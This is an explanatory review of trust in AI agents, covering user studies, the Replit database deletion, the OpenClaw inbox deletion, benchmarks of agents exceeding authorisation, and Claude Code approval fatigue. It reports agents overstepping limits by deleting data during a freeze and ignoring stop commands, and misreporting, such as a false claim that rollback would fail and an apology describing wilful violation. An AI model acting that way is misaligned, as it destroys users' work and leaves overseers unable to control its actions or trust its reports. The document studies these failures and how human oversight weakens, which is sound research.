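| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to approve the agent's action significantly more for the email than for any other task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without asking, and 18 wanted a preview. One acknowledged having told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review in case the student wanted to add or remove some context.

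Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction delegation regret, meaning the user regrets that the agent did more than they would have authorised, even if it did the work well. They distinguish it from disappointment at a bad result and from "automation surprise", in which an operator doesn't understand what a machine did or why. The students understood that OpenClaw had sent an email, and most thought the email was adequate or good. They objected because OpenClaw hadn't let them decide whether to send it.

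Delegation regret also differs from betrayal aversion, which is the fear of being let down. An agent can write a good email for a student, and the student can still regret having had no chance to read it first. Of the three parts of trust, the agent may have shown ability but failed on integrity, by making a decision the student considered their own.

The evidence for regret has some weaknesses. After each task, the researchers asked students to name its most confusing or risky aspect, which invited them to complain about the missing preview. The email also received the lowest success rating, so trust may have fallen partly because the work was worse. Every student used the same version of OpenClaw, so the experiment can't show how much a preview would have helped.

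Trust clearly varied with the task, as Lee and See's idea of functional specificity would predict. Pochampally and colleagues recommend letting users set permissions by type of action. A user could let an agent search files freely, require it to ask before sending any email, and have it ask once about writing files and remember the answer. An agent that does very different things would then not need a single level of autonomy for all of them, but users may leave the settings alone if there are too many.

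While planning the schedule, OpenClaw saved a file without mentioning it, which surprised eight students. Yet their average wish to approve actions in that task was only 2.55. So for a harmless file, people may be satisfied if the agent tells them what it has done, which interrupts them less than asking permission.

### Approving a plan before the agent starts

An agent can also show its whole plan before it begins and ask for approval once. This interrupts the user less than asking before every action, but it relies on the user to spot mistakes in advance. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this approach with 248 people and an agent built on GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than current ones. Participants used the agent for six simulated tasks, including exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan.

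All participants saw the agent's plans and said whether they trusted each one to produce the right outcome. Half could edit the plans. Separately, half could supervise the agent as it worked by approving each action, giving feedback or choosing a different action. Three of the original plans were correct and three had flaws.

People were very poor at telling the flawed plans from the correct ones. In He and colleagues' data, participants who could not edit the plans trusted about 87% of each. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, so participants had more reason to be careful with them.

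The worst case was a request to make two currency exchanges. The plan put both exchanges in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one. Between 80% and 89% of participants who could not edit this plan still trusted it. The plan mentioned everything the user had asked for, so only someone who remembered the one-action limit could see the fault.

The trust scores for the other flawed plans are harder to interpret because He and colleagues counted trust as correct only if the plan deserved full marks, and the agent sometimes succeeded with a mediocre plan. The plan for the credit card task scored three out of five, but the agent still completed the task correctly 78% of the time without help from users. Someone who trusted that plan was often right about the outcome, but the researchers counted their trust as misplaced.

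Letting people edit the plans did not improve their judgment. Editing fixed the currency task for only 10% to 13% of participants, and it made some good plans worse. Without later supervision, the alarm task succeeded 95% of the time when people left the correct plan alone and 75% of the time when they could change it.

Supervising the agent's actions helped more in the trip task. The plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, the task succeeded for 23% of those who could supervise the agent's actions and 6% of those who could not.

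Editing plans also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and supervising actions increased effort. Average success was 56% for people who did both and 54% for people who did neither, so for most tasks the extra work helped little. Today's agents would make fewer of these mistakes, but the remaining ones could be harder to find in a well-written plan.

### When a question is worth asking

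He and colleagues' results matter for deciding when an agent should ask, because a question prevents harm only if the user notices the problem. Let *q* be the chance that the user would not want the action, *d* the share of unwanted actions that the user catches when asked, *L* the minutes lost to each unwanted action and *c* the minutes needed to answer the question. Asking saves time on average when

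*qdL* > *c*.

For illustration, suppose that 5% of an agent's actions are unwanted, that users catch 60% of those and that each question takes half a minute. Asking is then worthwhile if an unwanted action costs more than

0.5 / (0.05 × 0.6) ≈ 17 minutes.

A user can delete an unwanted schedule file in a few seconds, so the agent should save the file and tell the user. An email that offends a professor could easily take more than 17 minutes to fix. LookOut used Horvitz's rule for acting, asking or staying silent, which similarly makes the choice depend on how much harm an unwanted action would do.

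If users catch only 15% of unwanted actions, roughly the share who distrusted the flawed currency plan, the threshold rises to about 67 minutes. A designer might respond by having the agent ask less often, but could also make mistakes easier to see. For the currency exchange, the agent could list its planned transactions so that a missing one would be easier to notice. Feng and colleagues also warn that users who have lost interest may approve an agent's actions without thinking.

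### Which actions people want to approve

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people want to be asked before an agent does something that is both irreversible and visible to someone else, and that high stakes alone are not enough. Their evidence on stakes is the assignment check, which they rated as the highest-stakes task, though people showed little wish to approve it first. But the agent, OpenClaw, only identified the right file and looked for missing materials, so the student could still check its answer before any harm was done. A fairer test would have let the agent submit the assignment.

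He and colleagues found some evidence that stakes do matter. The riskier a task seemed to participants, the less they tended to trust the agent's plan (correlation −0.29). The relationship is modest and concerns trust rather than the wish to approve, but it is a reason not to dismiss stakes on the basis of one file check.

The group chat results also suggest that irreversibility and visibility don't fully explain why people want to approve an agent's actions. Every message went to other people, and the agent couldn't take it back. If those two properties were enough, an agent that asked about every message should have earned more trust than one that never asked. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference in trust between the two when the agent used private facts, but they did find higher trust when it asked only about sensitive messages. People may accept an agent sending routine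 remarks to colleagues but want to read a formal email to a professor, who will judge them by it.

Sensitivity has the best experimental support of the three properties because Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned 450 people to different versions of the agent, but they measured trust, not whether people wanted to be asked. The evidence on visibility and irreversibility comes from one email task, although the students in it asked for approval directly and in very strong terms.

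The difference between 4.65 for the email and 2.85 or less for everything else is large enough to establish with twenty students, but a larger sample would not show which property of the email caused it. The email was irreversible and visible to others, but it also contained text the agent had written and went to someone with power over the student. Every student also did the tasks in the same order, so the email was the first time they saw OpenClaw do something they couldn't undo.

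Researchers could separate the effects of an action being meant for others, irreversible or sensitive by testing actions that have only one of these properties. An email that the sender can recall for ten minutes before anyone reads it is meant for others but reversible. Permanently deleting a private file is irreversible, but nobody else sees it. A private note about the user's health is sensitive, but it is reversible and not meant for others. Comparing how often people want to approve each action would be more informative than repeating the professor's email with hundreds of students.

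All four experiments also measured people's reactions after a single session. A student who wants to approve every email on the first day might no longer want to after OpenClaw has written 50 good ones. Or the student might still want approval prompts long after they have stopped reading them, and a questionnaire about preferences would not show that they had stopped.

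## OpenClaw and Replit: agents that overstepped and then apologised

The students who felt delegation regret when OpenClaw sent an email they had not seen had never told it to wait. Jason Lemkin and Summer Yue, however, had both told their agents not to act without permission. In July 2025, the coding agent Lemkin was using, from the software company Replit, deleted a live database. In February 2026, OpenClaw began clearing out Yue's inbox. Both agents then apologised as if they had knowingly broken the rule, though OpenClaw probably had not.

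### A database deleted during a freeze

Replit's customers describe the software they want, and its agent writes and runs the code. Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, blogged about Replit on 12 July, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* reports that he worked with the agent for nine days on an app for a database of business contacts. He thought he had two protections. According to SFist (2025), he had declared a "code and action freeze" and told the agent to show him all proposed changes before making them.

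Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies during the freeze. Lemkin could not stop it because he found out only when he came back to the project.

When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had run commands without authorisation and had panicked when its queries came back empty. "I destroyed months of work in seconds," it added. It also wrongly told him that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, would not work. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Lemkin got his data back, although accounts differ on whether he or Replit restored it.

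The agent's confession was therefore wrong about what Lemkin most needed to know. He seems to have believed it, perhaps because an agent that admits to a catastrophe doesn't appear to be hiding anything. He later told Fortune that he now knew AI systems "lie" and would have challenged the claim had he known this at the time.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". The company began separating test databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan and chat. These changes suggest that the freeze was only an instruction and that nothing prevented the agent from reaching the live data. But the word "freeze" implies a technical block, so Lemkin had reason to think one was in place.

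### An inbox cleared after an instruction to wait

Yue is a director of alignment at Meta, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. OpenClaw's makers had encouraged users to expect a lot from it. Ahmed (2026) notes in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website begins "Clears your inbox". The makers also quote a user who wrote, "It's running my company."

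Yue's confidence came mainly from her own tests, though. The agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. She had also deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in its files.

She then asked it to check her real inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The programmer Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm, the agent was already running commands to delete email, and Yue asked what was going on. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on, and one of its commands included a note to "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the computer hosting it and shut down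 its processes.

Commenters told Yue that the single word "stop" would have worked, because OpenClaw's developers had hard-coded it as a command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. In a test release numbered 24 February, a day after Yue's post, the developers added more phrases that halt the agent. These included two of Yue's three commands, "stop openclaw" and "do not do that", although the developers didn't mention her.

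If the commenters were right, the chat window had misled her about how to stop the agent. When an assistant converses fluently, a panicked user would reasonably expect it to understand "Do not do that" and would have no reason to suspect that only one exact word will stop it.

When Yue later asked the agent about deleting her emails without approval, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It acknowledged trashing and archiving hundreds of emails, told her she was right to be upset, and said it had saved a rule to show her its plan and get explicit approval before acting. "I'm sorry," it finished. "It won't happen again."

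### How the instruction probably disappeared

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. OpenClaw's *Compaction* explains that when a session approaches that limit, OpenClaw replaces the older messages with a summary and keeps the recent ones intact. Yue believed that the summary had left out her instruction to wait.

Her request was 100 characters long. If her real inbox held, for illustration, 500 emails of 1,000 characters each, the request would be about 1/5,000 of the text. A toy inbox with 20 such emails might never have filled the context window, so the agent would always have had her exact words. In that case, weeks of good behaviour on the toy inbox were no evidence that the safeguard would survive compaction. Tesla drivers who came to trust Autopilot after many uneventful trips had at least tested it on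 real roads.

Losing the instruction to wait doesn't by itself explain why the agent started deleting. According to Tom's Hardware, it was already archiving old email from other accounts when Yue added this inbox. If the summary kept that task but dropped the instruction to wait, the agent would have carried on with it in the new inbox.

This explanation is likely but not certain. Yue said she might have missed one of the instructions to be proactive, and only the summary itself could settle the question. The version of OpenClaw that its developers documented in November 2026 reserves part of the summariser's input for the user's older messages, keeps a copy of the current request, and warns the user if a summary fails its quality checks. The developers acknowledge that older details and pending requests may still be lost.

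### What the apologies implied

"I remember, and I violated it" suggests that the agent knew the rule, chose to break it and now regrets it. If compaction had removed the instruction, the agent could not have been defying it. Yue had indicated in her question that the agent acted without her approval, and a language model can produce "I remember" from that alone. The agent may also have recovered the instruction later, but that wouldn't show that it had the instruction while it was deleting email.

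The Replit agent's claim that it panicked is no more reliable. A model generates such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may be a plausible story about a person in the same position rather than a record of what the software did.

The apology matters because it can lead the user to the wrong remedy. A user who thinks the agent disobeyed may scold it and accept a promise to do better, while one who thinks it lost an instruction will store the instruction where compaction can't remove it, or give the agent no power to delete email. The OpenClaw agent did provide a partial remedy with its apology by saving the new rule in a memory file, where the text survives compaction. But the model might still fail to follow the rule, so the agent had no basis for promising not to repeat the mistake.

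Such a confession may also make the failure hurt more. If betrayal aversion works as Vanneste and Puranam suggest, people should mind a broken promise more than a faulty summary.

### Whether an apology restores trust

Much of the research on this question concerns robots. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that an apology combined with an explanation is among the most effective ways to repair trust. But *When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a review of apologies, denials, promises and explanations that found mixed results. In one experiment in which a robot failed repeatedly, none of the four fully restored trust, though the robot may have failed again before trust had time to recover.

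How well trust recovers also depends on why people think the failure happened. *When Robots Say No* describes one study in which an apology helped when people attributed the robot's error to a lack of competence. In another study, using a navigation task, explanations that blamed outside factors repaired trust best, and those that admitted a lack of integrity repaired it worst. "I violated it" is an admission about integrity. If Yue was right about compaction, saying that the software had lost her instruction would have been more accurate and might have done more to restore her trust.

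According to *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, Kim and Song found that human-like agents regained more trust when they blamed themselves, while machine-like agents regained more when they blamed circumstances. A company with a human-like product therefore has a reason to make it accept blame whatever the cause. But an agent can take responsibility for losing an instruction without claiming that it broke a rule on purpose.

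*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites research in which trust fell more sharply when a robot broke a promise than when it failed after a simpler attempt to repair trust. An agent that says "It won't happen again" may therefore regain some trust at first but lose more if it fails again. Apologies and explanations also lose their effect as failures accumulate.

Repairing the damage can restore more trust than apologising. *Oops, I Did It Again* describes an experiment in which robots that corrected their own mistakes without asking restored more trust than robots that waited for approval or did nothing. It isn't clear that this would hold for an agent whose mistake was acting without approval. If the agent had restored Yue's emails without asking, she might have been glad to have them back, or alarmed that it was acting in her inbox again.

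### Whether an apology predicts better behaviour

Restoring trust is only desirable if the agent will behave better, and an apology may be poor evidence of that. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four language models in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. They told each model how the last round had supposedly ended, let it decide whether to apologise, showed it the other player's decision, and then asked for its next move. The other player was a copy of the same model.

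The table shows how often each model cooperated after apologising for defecting. The figures in brackets, where Ufeoshi and colleagues report them, are for rounds in which the model didn't apologise.

| Model | It alone had defected | Both had defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% (41%) | 79% (51%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 99% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 49% (94%) |

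An apology from Claude was a fairly good sign that it would cooperate. After both players had defected, Mistral was much more likely to cooperate if it hadn't apologised. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected, so there were too few rounds without an apology to compare. Mistral also apologised when it had cooperated and the other player had defected. In all 30 such trials with no earlier history, both players apologised and then both defected.

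The study left it to the models whether to apologise, so these differences don't show that apologising changed what they did next. A game played for penalty points also differs greatly from managing someone's email. But the results show that similar words can precede very different behaviour, so a user needs to know a model's record before treating its apology as a sign of what it will do next.

### Whom people blame

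An agent that says "I violated it" presents itself as the culprit, and people are already inclined to blame an AI system if it chose the harmful action. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) asked British and American participants about an AI that made money for its user by hacking bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had only asked for money and the AI had chosen how to get it, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74. Ratings hardly changed when the AI also chose the goal, so choosing the means seems to be enough to attract blame.

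People still held humans to a higher standard than AIs. When the roles were reversed, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack the accounts, the person's blame rose to about 94.

Carro and Lagnado then added the AI's developer to the story. In the version where the AI chose the hacking, the developer had skipped security tests and the user had left the AI unsupervised. Participants blamed the user less than before, even though the user now had an extra fault, but judged the AI about the same. The user's blame also fell, from 50 to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. How a company describes its product could therefore affect how much people blame its customers.

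These results suggest that observers would be lenient with Yue, who had asked only for suggestions. Many commenters criticised her instead, and she called the incident a "rookie mistake". Her job probably explains much of the criticism, since people expect an alignment director to know better than an invented user in a short story.

Lemkin blamed Replit's product, and Masad accepted that the company had to fix it. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, worries that other companies will be less forthcoming. Ahmed quotes her warning about "accountability laundering", in which a company blames its algorithm. A first-person apology could make that excuse more convincing because the AI appears to accept responsibility. But people may still reject the excuse, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed the developer heavily while still blaming the AI. None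 of their stories included an apology, so its effect remains untested.

### How often agents overstep

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) shows that such behaviour is not confined to two users. The benchmark turns 44 documented cases into 286 simulated tasks, each with a list of actions that the user has not authorised and that the agent does not need to take to finish the task. Four models, each at two levels of reasoning effort and in three agent programs, attempted every task, for a total of 6,864 runs. The agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, with rates from 10.5% to 26.6% across the combinations. Another model judged the runs, and a person who checked 100 of them without seeing its verdicts agreed with it on 97. If the judge were wrong in 3% of all runs and always in the same direction, the true rate would be between about 16% and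 22%. The judge also looked only for the listed actions, so it would have missed other kinds of overstepping. Some cases depend on how strictly one reads the request. In one, a user asked an AI agent to send some performance dates to a booking agent, and it also sent the venue, city and ticket tier. The human checker counted this as overstepping, but the judge model did not.

Zhang and colleagues built their tasks from known failures and deliberately put pressure on the agents, so they go too far in writing that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one. One type of pressure was a large amount of ordinary material that could push an early restriction out of view, much as Yue's inbox seems to have done.

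How often agents overstep depends heavily on how tempting the tasks are. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), the models that completed the most tasks overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. But Cao and colleagues kept a task only if trial agents had overstepped in at least two of eight attempts, and they describe the benchmark as a stress test. They used fixed rules instead of a model to detect overstepping, which makes the verdicts more consistent. The least capable models overstepped less, partly because they did less. One overstepped in only 3% of runs but completed just 27% of its tasks.

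More reasoning didn't help in Zhang and colleagues' tests, where agents overstepped in 19.3% of runs at low reasoning effort and 19.1% at high effort. Asking the user might help, since agents that did so before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for the rest. But this is a correlation, and the agents may have asked more often in tasks where the limits were easier to see. The user was also a simulation that answered every question and refused every unauthorised action, while a real person may be busy or tired of being asked.

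## Claude Code: approval prompts that users stop reading

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits a developer's files and runs commands on their computer. Until August 2026, it normally asked before each step that could change something. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls the original settings "purposefully conservative", because every file edit and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer) needed approval. A developer who wanted a failing test fixed might have to approve an edit, a test run, a second edit and another run. Claude Code held back each action until the user answered, whereas Lemkin and Yue had only told their agents to wait.

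An approval prompt signals that the user is in charge, but it limits the agent's actual autonomy only if the user reads it. If the user presses "yes" by reflex, the agent acts almost as freely as it would without prompts, while the interface still makes it look as if a person is supervising. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) calls this approval fatigue, where "people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

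### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported on millions of interactions with the company's agents. People who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

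One reading is that people grow complacent because each uneventful session gives them a reason to check less, as uneventful drives did for Tesla owners. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without intervening. Among customers who built their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones.

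Anthropic prefers another interpretation, that users shift from approving actions to monitoring them. New users check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, which would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. *The human in the loop illusion*, an article in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber, also finds that the data don't simply show that nobody reviews anything.

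Some simple arithmetic shows how much the change of method could explain. Suppose that people interrupt at one fixed rate when they approve each action and at another when approval is automatic, and that automatic approval covers the same share of turns as of sessions. The only rates that fit both of Anthropic's figures are 1% and 21%:

- new users: 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%
- experienced users: 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

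The change of method could therefore explain the whole rise only if people interrupted about 20 times as often under automatic approval. That difference is very large, so something else probably contributed. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input.

The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The approval figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study came out averaged about five a day. Many interruptions also had little to do with catching errors. In Anthropic's sample, 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% happened because the user had enough help to continue alone.

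Supervising an agent less is over-trust only if the agent isn't reliable enough to justify it. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. But a user who supervises the agent less as it improves may be trusting it the right amount.

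### What developers watch for

A later survey, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), asked 203 people who used coding agents, most of whom used Claude Code, about monitoring and approval. Of these, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary. 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed the wrong way, and 51% because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34% had stepped in because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Such commands are presumably rarer than misunderstandings, so that figure alone doesn't show that developers overlook them.

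Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, not a significant difference. Reviewing the code doesn't make up for this, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished program.

Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve actions with less scrutiny, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions, but the gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted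 for how often and how long people had used agents.

Both readings seem partly right. Developers do monitor their agents, but they mainly check whether the work is what they wanted and pay much less attention to what the agent does along the way. This evidence is self-reported, so it may overstate or understate how closely they monitor.

The survey also suggests that developers don't vary an agent's autonomy much by activity. Differences between developers accounted for 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities such as testing and planning accounted for only 2.1%. If trust had the functional specificity that Lee and See describe, the activity should matter more. Most of the variation remained unexplained, though, and some of it may come from developers differing in which activities they trust their agents with.

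### Why users reject plans but approve commands

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users approved 97% of prompts for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented.

The 97% figure means little by itself, because if 97% of commands are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will also approve 97%. Anthropic accepts that most commands are probably routine, but argues that the high rate suggests many people are clicking by reflex. The contrast with plans is a little more informative, because it shows that users do reject some requests. But they may reject a plan because they would prefer another approach, whereas they have little reason to prefer an alternative to a command that lists the files in a folder.

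A plan is also much easier to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, finds that most prompts in real products show one line of raw command text, which gives the user very little information. For example, a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. A developer would have to open the script to know what they were approving. Plans and diffs (views that mark what has changed in a file) are more informative, and a developer can compare a plan with what they asked for. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action, including destructive commands.

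But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that people reject the right plans. In He and colleagues' laboratory study, most participants trusted the flawed plans.

Many users avoid the prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. By June 2026, almost half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broader than they looked. For example, a rule allowing any command that begins with "python" lets Claude Code do almost anything on the computer, because it can run any Python program.

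This behaviour doesn't necessarily mean that people trust the agent. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analyses 290 user reports, including some in which people allowed everything to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown less careful as the prompts became familiar, and that under deadlines they sometimes approved actions without reviewing them. A company therefore can't measure trust by counting approvals, because habit and deadlines also lead people to approve actions.

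### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

Anthropic also commissioned a test with a clear right answer. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it did no harm. Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused.

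Attention seemed to fall quickly. Even early in a session, testers blocked only about 17% of the dangerous commands, and after 50 or more prompts they blocked about 5%. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing of the dangerous prompt was random, so some of the drop could come from differences between the people who saw it early and those who saw it late.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own code at risk. This is a serious limitation, because a command that would be disastrous on a company's servers may do no harm in a practice environment, and some testers may have approved it for that reason. The same doubt applies to the people who followed a broken robot through artificial smoke. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. Developers may well do better than 13.6% on their own projects, but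 we can't tell from this study how much better.

The earlier rule for when a question is worth asking gives an idea of what this inattention costs. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds to answer. If users catch 17% of the dangerous commands, prompting saves time only when such a command would cost more than

5 / (0.001 × 0.17) ≈ 29,400 seconds,

or about eight hours. If they catch 5%, the threshold rises to about 28 hours. Losing a customer database could easily cost more than that, so even badly read prompts may be worthwhile where such a loss is possible. They are a poor bargain on a project where the developer can undo almost any mistake in minutes.

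### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic used these results to justify changing the default. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans began in auto mode, where software, instead of the user, reviews the agent's actions. Auto mode had blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In October Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would also start in auto mode on the same plans.

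Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent had done serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen which mode to work in, and Anthropic's product documentation, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends manual approval for "sensitive work" and unfamiliar code. Mistakes in the manual sessions may therefore have been more likely to cause serious harm, regardless of who or what was checking the agent's actions.

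Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the change. It reports that business customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, though this may be because more enthusiastic users adopted it first.

Critics mostly accepted that the prompts had failed. Vonk (2026), in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code*, had already moved all his work to auto mode, but objected that a default also applies to people who never thought about it. He wrote that Anthropic's whole argument rested on the 97% figure, which gives too little weight to the tester study, a much better piece of evidence. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post named after Anthropic's, agreed that constant confirmation doesn't make people safe. He noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims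 about attacks hidden in web pages and files. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach anything they could damage.

The new default removes a misleading cue, because a developer who knows that the agent acts alone can't mistake pressing "yes" for supervision. Vonk's objection matters here because someone who never noticed the change may still assume that the agent will ask. Others have already forgotten the prompts. In July 2026, four months after auto mode first appeared, an Anthropic engineer told Willison, "I don't even remember pressing yes and allow."

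### Whether supervision wears people down

Anthropic responded to inattentive users by giving them less to approve. In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that developers should do far more to keep users capable of supervising agents. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents wear down the abilities people need to supervise them.

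The argument is that users must do their own work and supervise the agent at the same time. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so people take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. They also do less of the work themselves, and lose both the skill to recognise a mistake and a clear picture of what is going on. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983, in which operators become less prepared for the rare occasions when they must step in as the machine does more of the work.

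Approvals could also create a feedback loop. If a developer treats them as evidence of good work and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Such evidence could be poor, since people in the tester study approved about 95% of plainly dangerous commands after 50 prompts.

That study supports the claim about attention better than the claim about skill. A fall from 17% to 5% within one session looks like fatigue or habit, and a break might reverse it. As evidence of lasting decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into other kinds of automation, users' own reports and early findings on brain activity in people who write essays with AI. The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users is some evidence against a general decline, although nobody has measured how many real mistakes those interruptions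 catch.

They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often many in a row. This distinction is fair, but software developers, unlike other users, can run tests and restore earlier versions, so they can often find a mistake afterwards and undo it. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

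Mitchell and colleagues' proposed remedies include asking people to record their own decision before they see the agent's, and giving them regular practice without AI. They would also plant known errors in an agent's work and give reviewers who miss them a break or more training, which would turn Anthropic's test into a routine safeguard. They don't test these remedies, and they admit that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may dislike designs that make them think harder.

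They also recommend saving people's attention for decisions that need it, which is partly compatible with automatic approval. Suppose again that one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and that a filter flags 89% of dangerous actions and 2% of harmless ones. If the user sees only flagged actions, about one prompt in 23 will involve a dangerous action, instead of one in 1,000. People would have a much better reason to read the prompts, but 11% of the dangerous actions would run without anyone seeing them.

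### Relying on a system without trusting it

*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that trust among daily chatbot users poorly fits the expectation that it grows as a system performs well and falls when it fails. In 2025 the researchers interviewed 51 people in the United States, Germany and Singapore, mostly in their homes and offices, about how they used AI over time. Many felt that AI had made them more capable, and this feeling often outweighed their doubts about its accuracy.

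A business owner whom the researchers call Rhonda asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors. It repeatedly assured her that the work was nearly done, then failed ten hours before the meeting, and she had to make the slides herself. She kept using it. The failure mattered little compared with the benefits she attributed to AI, which she believed had helped her leave a religious cult and taken her from 60% of her potential to over 80%.

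Beacock and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that traditional theories of trust may no longer explain how people use conversational AI. A salesman in the study said he would accept a small chance of error if the consequences seemed minor, which is the ordinary weighing of gains against losses. He and Rhonda simply counted larger gains than minutes saved per task. The researchers, several of whom work at Google, also recruited only people who used chatbots every day, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up after a bad failure.

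Many participants worried about becoming dependent. One man caught himself reaching for a chatbot to do a simple sum and told himself he was "getting dumb". People who doubted their own judgment tended to defer to the chatbot more. One woman spent so long revising emails with it that she berated herself for wasting time.

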